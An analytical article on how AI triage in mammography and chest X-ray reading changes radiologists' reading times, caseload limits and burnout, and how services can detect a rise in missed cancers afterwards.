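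The prevalence effect predicts more detections and more recalls when normal cases are removed from the list. The AI support could also explain both increases, since it pointed radiologists to suspicious areas they might have ignored. Both increases appeared only in ordinary digital mammography. In tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, the strategy removed a similar share of the work but left detections and recalls about the same. If higher prevalence were the main cause, the increases should have appeared in both types of imaging.

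When AI triage removes normal cases, the remaining cases take longer to read on average, 67 seconds in PRAIM instead of about 50 for the whole list, and readers may recall more of the women. A manager therefore cannot assume that the average reading time and recall rate will stay the same.

### One reading instead of two

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used AI triage to decide how many radiologists should read each case. The software scored every mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher.

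*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,915 women. It is the strongest evidence so far on whether AI triage leads to more missed cancers, because the trial randomly assigned women to the two groups and counted interval cancers over two years.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
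|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be chance. The result rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but does not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

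The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total found at screening or in the following two years. The published rates imply that radiologists detected about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the next two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later than that, or never. Finding them early may still be valuable, but the trial has not yet shown how valuable.

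Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports that AI reduced screen readings by 44%. The researchers did not measure the time saved. According to MedImaging, the group with AI needed 36,886 fewer readings among the first 80,000 or so women, and the researchers assumed that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. That gives a saving of about 740 hours. The true figure is probably lower, because the software mostly removed second readings of the cases it rated least suspicious, which tend to be quick to read.

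MASAI may also resolve the question that PRAIM left open. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that her team is running the software on the control group's mammograms. The team can then compare how well radiologists read low-risk cases with and without the score. Because the trial assigned women to groups at random, the comparison will not depend on readers' choice of viewer.

A French study looked more closely at what a second reader adds. In France, a mammogram goes to a second reader only if the first reader called it normal or benign. Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, reports that Benoît Mesurolle and colleagues ran AI software on 55,589 screening mammograms from 42,419 women. According to the study's registration on MedPath, all the mammograms had a normal or benign first reading. The software rated 76.6% of them as low risk.

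The 183 additional recalls that Murphy attributes to the AI must have come from the human second readers, because the researchers applied the software to mammograms from 2015 to 2019 long after the women had their results. Murphy also attributes 12 cancers to the AI, 11 of which were in the group that the software did not classify as low risk.

At one minute per case, second readers would have spent about 20 hours for each cancer they found in the riskier pile and about 710 hours for the one cancer they found in the low-risk pile. If the software had decided who got a second reading, it would have saved those 710 hours, but that cancer would have been missed.

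RT Medical, a radiology company, also reports interval cancer rates of 0.47 per 1,000 low-risk cases and 2.16 per 1,000 others. These rates imply about 20 interval cancers after low-risk mammograms, so second readers had found only one of about 21 cancers in the low-risk group, compared with 11 of about 39 in the other. They did not know which cases the software would rate low risk, so a low-risk label cannot explain why they found so few. Many of these cancers were probably invisible at screening, or too faint for either reader or the software to recognise. A second reader with more time might not have found many more.

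The French result supports dropping the second reading of low-risk cases. It gives less support for dropping the first reading, because a radiologist had already examined every mammogram in the study and had presumably sent patients with suspicious ones for more tests.

### Twelve seconds for a normal chest X-ray

Hospitals also use AI triage for chest X-rays. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) tested it at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists first reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. At least four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays with the most urgent ones first and with a tool that turned the AI's findings into a draft report.

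| AI rating | Share of X-rays | Median time without AI | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39% | 2 min | 12 s |
| Not urgent | 16% | 2 min | 33 s |
| Urgent | 42% | 2 min | 55 s |
| Critical | 3% | 3 min | 1 min 56 s |

The AI session always came second, so the radiologists had already seen every X-ray. A different computer system timed each session, and the one in the first session seems to have recorded only whole minutes. The draft reports also saved typing and dictation. The time saved by triage alone is therefore likely to be much smaller than the saving in the table.

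The researchers did not assess accuracy, but they recorded how radiologists changed the AI's findings. Radiologists removed at least one finding from 47% of the X-rays and added one that the AI had not flagged to only 3%. This could mean that the software missed very little, or that radiologists checked its marks carefully but did little searching of their own. A radiologist can remove a finding by checking only the spot that the software marked, but has to search the rest of the image to add one.

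In an earlier test at the same hospital, the software's sensitivity for its different categories ranged from 82% to 93%, so it puts some X-rays in the wrong group. Oestmann's observers needed about four seconds to look for lung cancer alone, so twelve seconds is a tight limit for finding every possible abnormality and approving a report.

The time savings were much smaller in the trial of four commercial chest X-ray systems, which found no gain in accuracy. EMJ reports that only three of the five radiologists read significantly faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case. For fluid around the lungs and for nodules, some combinations of radiologist and software were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because false alarms increased. Yet four of the five radiologists felt more confident with AI. Managers who ask readers whether they can handle more cases with AI may therefore get overly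 optimistic answers.

It is unclear whether AI saves reading time across radiology. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) cites a systematic review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. About two thirds of the studies that measured time found a decrease, but the reviewers found no significant effect when they combined the comparable ones. More than half of the 48 studies had a declared or potential conflict of interest.

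### The saving across a radiologist's whole job

Halving the number of screen readings frees much less than half of radiologists' time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated the saving for Norway, where two radiologists read each of about 247,000 screening examinations in 2024. At one minute per reading, this took 6.5 full-time years of work, equal to 9% of the radiologist posts at the country's 16 breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 years, or 4.5% of those posts.

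One minute per reading is a generous assumption. Readers averaged 41 seconds, excluding readings of more than ten minutes, and half of all readings took 25 seconds or less. At 41 seconds each, the saving would be about 3% of radiologists' total work.

A small rise in recalls could cancel this saving, because each recalled woman needs about an hour of a radiologist's time, as much as AI saves on 60 women. If replacing a reader caused more than one extra recall per 60 women, radiologists would have more work than before. Norway recalls 3.2% of women, so the saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.9%. A 14.8% relative rise, as in Córdoba, would take the rate to 3.7% and use up more than a quarter of the saving.

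The type of triage also matters. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière combined the results of earlier studies and concluded that triage consistently halves the reading workload without reducing detection. They warn that using AI as the second reader may simply move the work to the meetings where radiologists settle disagreements.

Before raising anyone's quota, a manager should therefore work out what share of the job the software affects. If screen reading takes 9% of a radiologist's time and AI halves it, she could take on about 5% more work overall. A manager who expected 44% more from her after hearing that AI cut the workload by 44% would badly overload her.

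### Higher caseloads and burnout

No study in radiology appears to have measured accuracy after a hospital used AI to give each radiologist more cases, most of them difficult. PRAIM and MASAI compared cancer detection with and without AI, and the workload savings in MASAI, Córdoba and France are counts of readings that the software made unnecessary. The nearest evidence comes from cervical screening, where screeners who used imaging machines missed more as they examined more slides.

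New trials may fill this gap. Euronews' *Royaume-Uni : un vaste essai testera l’IA pour accélérer le dépistage* (2026) reports that a large British trial will test whether AI can speed up breast screening. The trial would be most useful to employers if it recorded how many cases each radiologist reads per day, as well as how many readings the programme needs.

Higher caseloads could also cause harm more slowly, through burnout. Parikh and Lexa cite a review in which burnt-out doctors had about twice as many patient safety incidents as others. The two surveys that directly tested whether AI relieves burnout, both from China, had conflicting results. In the larger one, Liu and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists and found burnout in 40.9% of those who used AI and 38.6% of those who did not. Burnout was more common among those who used AI more, and the risk was higher still for AI users with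 a heavy workload or a low opinion of the software. In the smaller one, Fang and colleagues found that radiologists who had used AI for longer were less burnt out.

Neither survey can show how AI affects people, because each collected answers only once. The busiest hospitals may be the first to buy AI, which would make it look harmful. Radiologists who dislike it may leave or stop using it, which would make long-term use look beneficial. The difference in the larger survey is also only 2.3 percentage points. The interaction between AI use and workload is more relevant to a manager, since it suggests that adding AI and cases together may be worse for staff than adding AI alone.

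Parikh and Lexa give reasons why removing normal cases could make the job harder. Radiologists use normal scans to refresh their memory of healthy anatomy and to teach trainees. A day of nothing but complicated cancer scans may be exhausting, even if the total reading time is the same. Many American radiologists also earn more when they complete more relative value units, which may not reflect how difficult a case is. If the software removes the quick cases and the pay formula stays the same, radiologists will have to rush the difficult ones to maintain their income.

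Some radiologists also add a sentence to the report explaining why they disagree with a false alarm from the AI, partly because they fear a jury would blame them more for missing a finding that the software had flagged. A time budget based only on looking at images would leave out the time this takes.

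## Calculating a time budget when AI sorts the cases

AI triage changes which cases reach the reader, so managers who introduce it have to recalculate the time budget. They need the average reading time for each class of case, the share of each class in the list, and the share of the shift spent on other work. With the reading times from German breast screening, removing 59% of the mammograms saves only 46% of the reading time, because the remaining cases take longer on average. If the hourly quota stays the same, readers have a quarter less time for each remaining case than they had before.

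### From reading times to cases per shift

The manager first divides the cases into classes that take different amounts of time, such as mammograms with and without a normal tag. She times readers on each class when nobody is hurrying them and weights each average by the share of cases she expects in that class. She then divides the reading time in a shift by the result:

cases per shift = (H − N) / (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …)

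H is the length of the shift, and N is the part of it for everything except reading. The share of cases in the first class is w₁, and their mean reading time is t₁. The sum in the denominator is the time budget for an average case.

Some other work, such as phoning a surgeon about an urgent finding, comes with particular cases and belongs in t. Calls from the wards don't depend on how many cases the reader has, so they belong in N. If software removes the normal cases, N stays the same, and most of the follow-up work stays too, because it comes from the cases that remain.

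If the standard deviation of reading times in a class of cases is about as large as the mean, a manager needs to time about 400 cases in that class to estimate the mean to within 10%.

Working conditions affect reading time even more. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology reporting figures for service planning 2022* (2022) gives average times for 187 radiologists at seven NHS trusts over three years. They took 15 minutes to read a CT scan of one body region during the day, 10 minutes in the evening or at night, and 7 minutes when they read in their own time for a fee per scan. A four-hour session allows 16 scans at 15 minutes each, or 34 at 7 minutes each.

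Evening and night lists contained few complex scans, which partly explains the 10 minutes. The fee-paid lists did include cancer follow-ups, so fewer interruptions or the wish to earn more may explain the 7 minutes. The figures do not include accuracy, so a manager cannot assume that the fastest time was unhurried. All three times also leave out any time the radiologist spent looking at the images before she opened the report for editing, because timing started only then.

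### Calls, teaching and other work

Yu and colleagues found that on-call radiologists received an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour night and spent 108 minutes on them. Suppose a radiologist also needs 30 seconds to find her place after each call, which adds 36 minutes, and takes an hour of breaks. That leaves 516 minutes for reading, enough for 51 scans at 10 minutes each. Dividing the whole shift by 10 minutes would overestimate her capacity at 72 scans.

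Computer timings often already include some of these calls, so a manager who uses those timings and also subtracts the time for all calls from the shift counts some calls twice.

Teaching can take even more time than calls. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests, from anecdotal evidence, that a junior trainee reduces a consultant's reporting by about a third. It also cites an Irish system that puts work with no countable output at an average of 32% of radiologists' time, and 52% in larger teaching hospitals.

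Estimates of the time for a single scan differ widely depending on how much work they include besides reading and reporting. Kwee, Amasha and Kwee (2024), in *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, asked 144 radiologists how long they took to read and report MRI scans of joints. The median answer for a knee was 8 minutes. A working group of the Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists had estimated 16 minutes, but that estimate included tasks such as clarifying the request, planning the scan and phoning the referring doctor. A manager who allowed 8 minutes per knee and expected radiologists to do these tasks too would be giving them about half the time they need.

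### Staffing with the German figures

In the AI group of PRAIM, the German screening study, 59.4% of the mammograms had a normal tag. With mean reading times of 39 seconds for these and 67 seconds for the others, the average for the whole list is:

(0.594 × 39) + (0.406 × 67) = 50.4 seconds

The table shows what happens if the software removes the tagged cases. The last column assumes that the manager keeps the old hourly quota.

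| | Whole list | Tagged cases removed | Tagged cases removed, old quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 50 s | 67 s | 50 s |
| Cases per hour | 71 | 54 | 71 |
| Hours for one reader to cover 1,000 women | 14.0 | 7.6 | 5.7 |

Removing 59% of the cases saves only 46% of the hours because the removed cases take less time to read than the rest. A manager who expects hours to fall by 59% will schedule 5.7 hours for work that takes 7.6. In a four-hour session with half an hour of calls and breaks, a reader can read 250 cases from the whole list but only 188 of the untagged cases.

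A quota based on PRAIM's median reading times instead of the mean times would be about 158 cases an hour, more than twice the readers' actual rate.

Eisemann and colleagues measured the 39 seconds with readers who could see the tag, so the figure may be too low for a service that does not use AI yet. If that service's readers spend 50 seconds on the same mammograms, the whole list averages 57 seconds and removing the tagged cases saves 52% of the time. The 39 seconds is also a poor target for a service that keeps the tagged cases, because the tag may have led readers to look too briefly, and a quota based on their times would then force other readers to do the same.

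The 67 seconds may also be too low. Parikh and Lexa point out that radiologists read screening images efficiently because they go through large batches without interruption. Radiologists might not keep up that pace on a list of only the less clear cases, so a service should time its readers again after the change.

Consensus conferences, which both readers attend, reduce the saving further. In PRAIM, 5% of the tagged cases and 23% of the untagged cases went to a conference. Suppose each conference takes two minutes of a reader's time. The average time per case becomes 65 seconds (55 cases an hour) for the whole list and 95 seconds (38 cases an hour) for the untagged cases. Removing the tagged cases then saves 41% of the hours.

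### Best search time after triage

The stopping rule from industrial inspection also supports spending more time on each remaining case. Under that rule, the best search time grows by τ × ln(r) when prevalence rises r-fold, where τ is the mean time a searcher needs to find a target. Removing the tagged cases in PRAIM raises prevalence about 2.4-fold, so the best time grows by about 0.9τ.

With the 20-second τ from the factory example, that is 18 seconds. A manager who keeps the quota of 71 an hour instead takes away 17 seconds. The 18 seconds is added to the best time for the whole list, not to the 67 seconds, because readers already slow down for the less clear cases.

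The rule also suggests that readers divide their time badly between the two groups. Suppose a radiologist costs $200 an hour and τ is 20 seconds for every mammogram. Spending 39 seconds on a tagged case is then justified only if detecting a cancer is worth at least $60,000. At that value, the best time for an untagged case would be 135 seconds, twice what readers spent.

These numbers are too rough for setting a quota. Cancers in tagged cases are probably harder to see, and extra time on untagged cases may stop helping long before 135 seconds, as it did for the IBM inspectors. But time would still be more useful on the untagged cases even if all these numbers had large errors, because cancer is about 120 times as common there.

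### Minimums, caps and credits

A manager can turn the calculation into several kinds of rule, which differ in how well they work when AI changes the mix of cases.

A minimum time per case prevents the shortest readings but does little to control the workload. With a minimum of 30 seconds, a reader could still be told to examine 120 mammograms an hour. That minimum would also slow down most readings of tagged cases, half of which took 16 seconds or less in PRAIM. A forced delay also doesn't ensure that the reader looks in the right place.

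Radiologists also fear that lawyers would use a minimum reading time against them. In a US case from 2020, a radiologist had missed bleeding around a man's brain. Computer records showed he or she had spent 6 minutes 27 seconds on CT scans of the head and neck. The man's lawyer argued that this pace, half a second per image, was careless, and the argument contributed to a larger settlement. If there were an official minimum, a lawyer could present any faster reading as negligent, even if the scan was obviously normal.

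A volume cap is easier to enforce, but it becomes wrong as soon as the mix of cases changes. If a manager sets a cap of 250 mammograms a session for the whole list and the software then removes the tagged cases, reading 250 of the remaining ones takes 4.7 hours, although the session has only 3.5 hours of reading time. An hourly cap prevents readers from rushing through the list in the morning, but it also prevents a reader who spends 20 minutes on one difficult scan from making up the time on easy ones later. The US rule for cervical screeners avoids both problems by limiting the daily total and the average pace.

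A limit set in weighted credits adjusts automatically to the mix of cases. If an average mammogram from the whole list counts as 1 credit, a tagged one counts as 0.77 and an untagged one as 1.33. A limit of 250 credits then allows 250 cases from the whole list or 188 untagged ones, either of which takes three and a half hours.

But the weights have to come from measured times, and existing credit systems often have another purpose. Brady, Loewe and colleagues note in *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* (2025) that countries developed relative value units mainly to decide payment. The Royal College of Radiologists says such systems leave out second opinions, checks of trainees' reports and the double reading of mammograms. Credit totals can also fail to show a loss of quality, as happened when cervical screeners sped up and did fewer full reviews.

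Brady and colleagues looked for a usable staffing standard in the 27 EU countries and found none. They propose calculating the number of radiologists from the hours each scanner runs. This is a practical way to plan a department, but it would not account for AI triage, because the scanner runs just as long whether a person or software clears the images.

Limits for individual readers make sense because reading times differ between people. In the survey by Kwee and colleagues, time estimates for a knee MRI ranged from 2 to 60 minutes. Radiologists with less than five years' experience gave estimates 5 to 7 minutes longer than those with more than ten years, after adjustment for age, training and other differences. Only 9% of the people surveyed answered, and they estimated their times. Still, a limit based on the average would probably rush less experienced readers.

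A higher limit for someone who seems especially accurate is harder to justify, because individual accuracy is hard to measure precisely. A reader who examines 10,000 women's mammograms a year sees about 64 detectable cancers at the German rate. If she misses 20% of them, the margin of error on her miss rate is about 10 percentage points either way, even if the service finds every cancer she missed. Personal limits may also restrain few people, as in American cervical screening.

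The last option is to let readers choose their own pace, which inspection experiments support. But pay and queues also influence the pace they choose. The British radiologists who took 7 minutes per scan instead of 15 were free to go slower, but they would have earned less per hour.

Most services would probably do best to limit the total weighted credits in a session and let readers divide their time as they like. New readers should start with a lower limit. A minimum reading time is more useful as a warning sign than as a rule, if the manager compares it with a reader's average time on normal cases, as in colonoscopy.

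### National reading guidance

Few countries have official figures for radiologists. Ivanovic and colleagues report the British figures from 2012 and the Japanese ones from 2022, but do not explain how either country arrived at them. They also note that the American College of Radiology has issued no such official guidelines. Britain replaced its guidance in 2022.

| Guidance | CT or MRI scans per hour | Minutes per scan |
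|---|---|---|
| UK, 2012 | Up to 6, or up to 2 if complex | 10, or 30 if complex |
| UK, 2022 | 4 CT scans of one region, or 1.5 of four regions | 15 or 40 |
| Japan, 2022 | Up to 4 | 15 |
| United States | None | – |

The newer British figures are expected averages. The Royal College of Radiologists says departments should use them for planning, and should not treat them as a minimum or maximum or use them to manage individuals. Many radiologists will exceed them.

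The College started from the measured times of the 187 radiologists and added time for looking at images before opening the report and for loading the next scan. The additions vary widely. The guidance allows 15 minutes for a CT scan of one region, exactly the daytime average, so it adds nothing. For scans of four regions, it allows 40 minutes, although the measured average was 18. The writers agreed on the figure for X-rays, 80 in four hours, after reviewing data from London. The guidance therefore relies on expert judgement at least as much as on measurement, and the calculation did not take accuracy into account.

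Surveys of opinion give similar numbers. In one that Kwee and colleagues cite, the median answer was that a neuroradiologist can safely read 32 CT or MRI scans in a full day, or four an hour for eight hours. Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a stricter limit of 19 to 26 scans. Over a nine-hour shift, 26 scans would allow almost 21 minutes each, including all other work.

None of these figures accounts for AI triage. If a department uses AI to remove its easiest scans, the remaining scans will probably each take longer than the British guidance allows, because the College assumed mainly routine cases with some complex ones.

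### Whether limits should be mandatory

Ivanovic and colleagues argue that American radiology should limit the number of scans per shift. They point out that deaths in commercial aviation and from anaesthesia have each fallen by 97% since the mid-twentieth century, and hope that limits combined with specialist reading could bring similar gains. The comparison with aviation is weak, because airlines also benefited from better aircraft and many other changes. Frank Lexa, who co-wrote the review of burnout, has also argued for limiting caseloads, and for shifts of 8 to 10 hours.

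Opponents of a limit reply that nobody knows how many scans a radiologist can read accurately in a day, that readers differ too much for one number to suit everyone, and that a limit would leave scans unread. They cite the 80-hour weekly limit for doctors in training, which New York introduced in 1989. Bertrand Bell, who led the commission behind it, later wrote that he had devised it "on my porch" by informal reasoning. Trainees slept better, but a meta-analysis found no consistent benefit for patients.

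The opponents are right that the evidence does not establish a specific cap. Ivanovic's cut-offs are unstable, and the national figures do not come from error rates. But a department without a cap still has a workload, which depends on how many scans arrive and how many radiologists it employs. The evidence doesn't show that this workload is safe either, and the opponents accept that accuracy must fall at some point as workload rises.

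They would prefer to measure how each radiologist's accuracy changes with speed before anyone sets limits. But if each comparison needed about 1,800 scans at each speed, as in the abdominal CT example, a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day would need 45 working days at each speed, and someone else would have to check every scan. If limits had to wait for each person's results, they would probably never be set, but studies of groups are feasible.

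The objection about unread scans is more serious. Suppose radiologists at a hospital read 40 scans a day and a new rule limits them to 26. Without more staff, the hospital can read only 65% of its scans. At first, patients wait a few extra days. But the backlog grows every month, and if the hospital reads scans in order of arrival, a patient scanned after a year will wait six and a half months for the report.

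At the neuroradiology department's error rates, the limit would prevent about 0.6 recorded errors among the 650 of every 1,000 scans that radiologists still read. If the records contain only a tenth of all errors, it would prevent about 6. This could justify delaying the other 350 scans by a few days. But if 1% of all scans show a new cancer, then after a year 10 patients in every 1,000 would wait months to learn of it.

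Delays already harm patients. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census, 79% of the heads of UK radiology departments said they knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays from staff shortages. Radiologists missed the 28-day reporting target for over a million imaging studies in 2024–25. The College also cites evidence that each month's delay in cancer treatment raises the risk of death by about 10% in some settings.

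A limit of 26 therefore makes sense for this hospital only if it can staff about 54% more shifts. The UK already has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than the College thinks it needs, and 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025. A strict national cap there would probably harm more patients than it helped.

More modest limits are easier to defend. A department can spread the workload of its heaviest shifts more evenly without leaving any scan unread. It can also avoid raising anyone's quota after introducing AI until it has measured how long the remaining cases take to read. If it adopts a cap, it should exempt urgent scans and track waiting times as closely as the error rate.

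### When the caseload has to rise

Suppose a breast screening service examines 5,000 women a month, with two readings each, and expects 6,500 a month next year. At the German reading times, its radiologists now spend 140 hours a month on reading. The table shows four ways to handle the increase.

| Choice | Reading hours per month | What the service gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings for everyone at the usual pace | 182 | 42 more hours of radiologists' time |
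| Two readings for everyone at a faster pace | 140 | 23% of the time for each case |
| One reading of tagged cases, two of the others | 140 | The second reader's chance to catch cancers in tagged cases |
| No reading of tagged cases, two of the others | 98 | Any cancers in tagged cases |

The second and third choices take the same number of hours, but the third is much safer, because it saves time only on cases that rarely contain cancer.

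The service detects about 42 cancers a month. With the fourth choice, it would miss about one every one or two months that its readers would otherwise have found, but it would need 42 fewer hours than now. Spending those hours on the remaining cases might make up for some of the missed cancers, though no trial has tested this. The third and fourth choices both depend on the software performing as well as it did in Germany, and extra recalls could use up part of the time saved.

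Hospitals usually read CT and MRI scans only once, so they have no second reading to drop. Many British hospitals pay for help instead. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, they spent £362 million in 2025 on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff. Outsourcing protects the time of the hospital's own radiologists, but the company then decides how long its readers spend on each scan. It also creates extra work, such as double-checking the company's reports, which concerned 90% of department heads.

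The hospital could also do fewer scans. Brady and colleagues estimate that at least 20% to 30% of imaging is unnecessary. But someone has to review the requests, and an overly strict reviewer may refuse a scan that would have shown an abnormality.

Radiologists can read more cases without spending less time on each if other staff take on some of their non-reading work. Among UK departments that gave tasks to other staff or hired more administrators, 70% reported higher productivity, compared with 28% of those that introduced AI. If a radiologist spends one hour of a four-hour session on calls and paperwork, and a colleague takes on half of that work, she can read 17% more cases at the same pace. The hospital has to pay the colleague, and doctors on the wards lose some of their direct access to a radiologist.

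## Checking for missed findings after the budget takes effect

A tighter time budget can look successful for years while readers miss more. Reports come out sooner and the backlog starts to shrink right away. False alarms also come to light quickly, because recalled women have more tests within weeks. But a missed cancer looks the same as a correct clear result until the woman falls ill or someone reviews her images. A manager therefore has to arrange these reviews, and they should begin before the budget changes to provide a baseline for later results.

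### Error rates depend on how people look

Published error rates for radiologists differ about a hundredfold, mostly because researchers looked for errors in different ways. The first two rates in the table below come from the teleradiology practice and from the neuroradiology department that Ivanovic and colleagues studied. Babiarz and Yousem had colleagues review 1,000 examinations together with the original reports (*Quality Control in Neuroradiology*, 2012). Morozov, Guseva and colleagues describe a remote review of 23,199 CT and MRI studies in Moscow (*Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology*, 2018). Guérin, Jamali and colleagues had radiologists in Montreal read 119 head CT scans a second time without seeing the first report (*Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, 2015).

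| How people looked for errors | Errors or important disagreements |
|---|---|
| Second readings and internal checks at the teleradiology practice | 0.15% |
| Corrected reports and three random reviews per shift in neuroradiology | 0.24% |
| Review with the first report in view | 2.0% |
| Remote review in Moscow | 6% |
| Second reading without the first report | 15.1% |

Part of the difference arises because the neuroradiology department divided its errors by all the examinations its radiologists had read, although nobody looked again at most of them. Three reviews in a typical shift of 34 examinations cover about 9% of the work. If every recorded error had come from those reviews, the rate among reviewed cases would be about 2.7%, close to the 2.0% that Babiarz and Yousem found.

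Seeing the first report also greatly affects how often reviewers disagree with it. In a meta-analysis of 58 studies, described in Health Imaging's *Reference ranges identified for discrepancy rates in adult CT studies*, reviewers who knew what the first radiologist had written had a major disagreement with her in 2% of cases, compared with 12.1% for reviewers who did not. The second figure has a wide confidence interval, from 4.4% to 29.4%, and the two groups of studies covered different scans. Guérin and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who reads the report first may stop searching once she has confirmed what it says. She may also be charitable to a colleague. In an American College of Radiology survey, a third of respondents admitted that their practice underreported disagreements.

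But a disagreement is not always an error. Most of the disagreements in Montreal made no difference to the patient's treatment, and either reader could have been wrong. If exactly one reader was wrong each time, the error rate per report was 7.6%. Brady describes a study in which three radiologists reinterpreted 60 abdominal CT scans. They had major disagreements with other people's reports in 26% of cases and with their own earlier reports in 32%.

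A manager can therefore judge a time budget by comparing the department's error rate before and after the change, if the method of measuring it stays the same, but not by comparing that rate with a published one. The reviewers also need protected time. If they have to fit reviews into a busier shift, they may skim those cases too and miss errors, so the tighter budget could lower the recorded error rate.

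### How many cancers it takes to detect a decline

Suppose a breast screening service detects 81% of cancers, and a shorter time budget lowers this to 76%. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Why we still miss breast cancers*, cite an estimate that screening misses 10% to 30% of cancers, so both figures are realistic. The number of cancers needed in each period, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

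n = 7.85 × (0.81 × 0.19 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.05²

This gives about 1,060 cancers each before and after the change. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. If 1% of women have cancer, the service has to screen about 106,000 women in each period. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a North American rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women, which would raise the number screened in each period to about 300,000.

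At 1% prevalence, a service that screens 60,000 women a year would need 21 months of data from before the budget takes effect and 21 months from after, then about two more years for interval cancers to appear. By the end of the second 21 months, its readers would have missed 53 more cancers than they would have at the old pace.

A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year is unlikely to see the decline in its own outcomes. It would expect 24 missed cancers a year instead of 19, but chance alone could easily move the number by eight either way. Comparing one year with the next would detect the increase only about one time in seven, so finding "no significant change" after shortening reading times is weak evidence that misses haven't increased. Clinics can pool their results, but a single clinic needs a measure that responds sooner.

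### Reading cases again

Guérin and colleagues used a method that other departments could copy. Software sent randomly chosen head CT scans back into the next day's list as if they were new. The eight radiologists knew about the study but could not tell which scans belonged to it, because these made up less than 1% of their patients. A third doctor compared the two reports. If the second report left out something that was in the first, the radiologist who wrote the second looked at the scan again and corrected the report if necessary, so patients could benefit from the check.

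Re-reading randomly chosen cases catches ordinary misses under ordinary working conditions, but only if reviewers complete the re-reads. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013), software assigned 2,241 random cases for review and radiologists completed 1,705. If reviewers skip the long or awkward cases, the cases they complete are no longer a random sample.

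The method suits CT better than breast screening. A random sample of 1,000 mammograms contains about two missed cancers whether readers miss 19% or 24% of cancers, so it is too small to show the difference. Services where two people read every mammogram can instead count the cancers that only the second reader found, as the English study of reading volumes did. This count will understate the harm if both readers have less time and start to miss the same cancers.

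Cases that AI has tagged normal need a separate check, because a random sample of the whole list reveals little about them. The re-reader should see them mixed with other cases and without the tag. If she finds no misses in n tagged cases, the true miss rate is probably below 3/n, so finding none in 300 chest X-rays suggests a rate below about 1%. For very rare misses, this check takes too long to be practical. If the normal tag caused German readers to miss one cancer in 9,600 tagged mammograms, someone re-reading at their average pace would need about 104 hours per missed cancer.

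Reviewers can use interval cancers to find cases where something may have gone wrong. These cancers also show actual harm, but they appear too late for a service to stop a bad time budget in its first year. Reviewers have to decide whether each cancer was visible on the earlier mammogram, and knowing that cancer was found later affects their judgement. In a study that Brady cites, reviewers saw signs of cancer on 41% of earlier mammograms when they read them blind and on 75% when they knew what later images had shown. A service should therefore mix the earlier mammograms with normal ones before anyone reviews them.

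It can then check whether the visible misses came from tagged cases or from late in a session. It has to divide these counts by the number of cases read under each condition.

### Test sets and planted cancers

Test sets, in which readers examine cases whose answers the organisers know, are quick and can include as many cancers as needed. But they can underestimate how often readers miss cancers in ordinary work. When Evans and colleagues added cancers to radiologists' ordinary work, the radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% in a later test. A manager who relied on the test would have underestimated misses by more than half.

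Test sets are still useful for finding the cause of a problem. If a reader does well on the test but blind re-readings of her daily work show many missed findings, she probably has the skill and lacks time or attention. If she does badly on both, more time per case may not help.

Planting known cases in live work measures detection under real conditions. Evans and colleagues did this, and airports do it with images of fake weapons. Planting cases also makes rare misses faster to measure. A service can plant cancers that the software wrongly tagged as normal and learn in months how often readers overlook them. Otherwise, it would have to wait for thousands of tagged cases to include one such cancer.

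Measuring small changes takes many planted cases. With 50 planted cancers, a miss rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 65% takes about 140 planted cancers in each period. A service that screens 5,000 women a month could reach that number by planting 12 a month for a year, which would raise prevalence only from 1% to about 1.2%.

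Planting many more fake cases would change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In the simulated screening tasks of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants found more targets when researchers added fake ones, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, to 20%. They had become more willing to report a target, but no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. A hospital also has to make sure that nobody acts on the report of a planted case, which is harder with medical records than in baggage screening.

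### What timing logs can show

Computers in radiology departments record when a reader opens and signs each case. A department cannot count misses from these logs, but it can see within days whether a new budget has changed how people work.

If a department sets a minimum reading time of 30 seconds and many readings then last 30 to 33 seconds, readers are probably waiting for the timer. If the time spent on similar cases drops sharply in the last two hours of a shift, readers may be rushing to finish. The drop is a reason to re-read some of those cases, but it doesn't prove harm. Mammogram readers in England sped up by a quarter during long sessions with no significant loss of detection.

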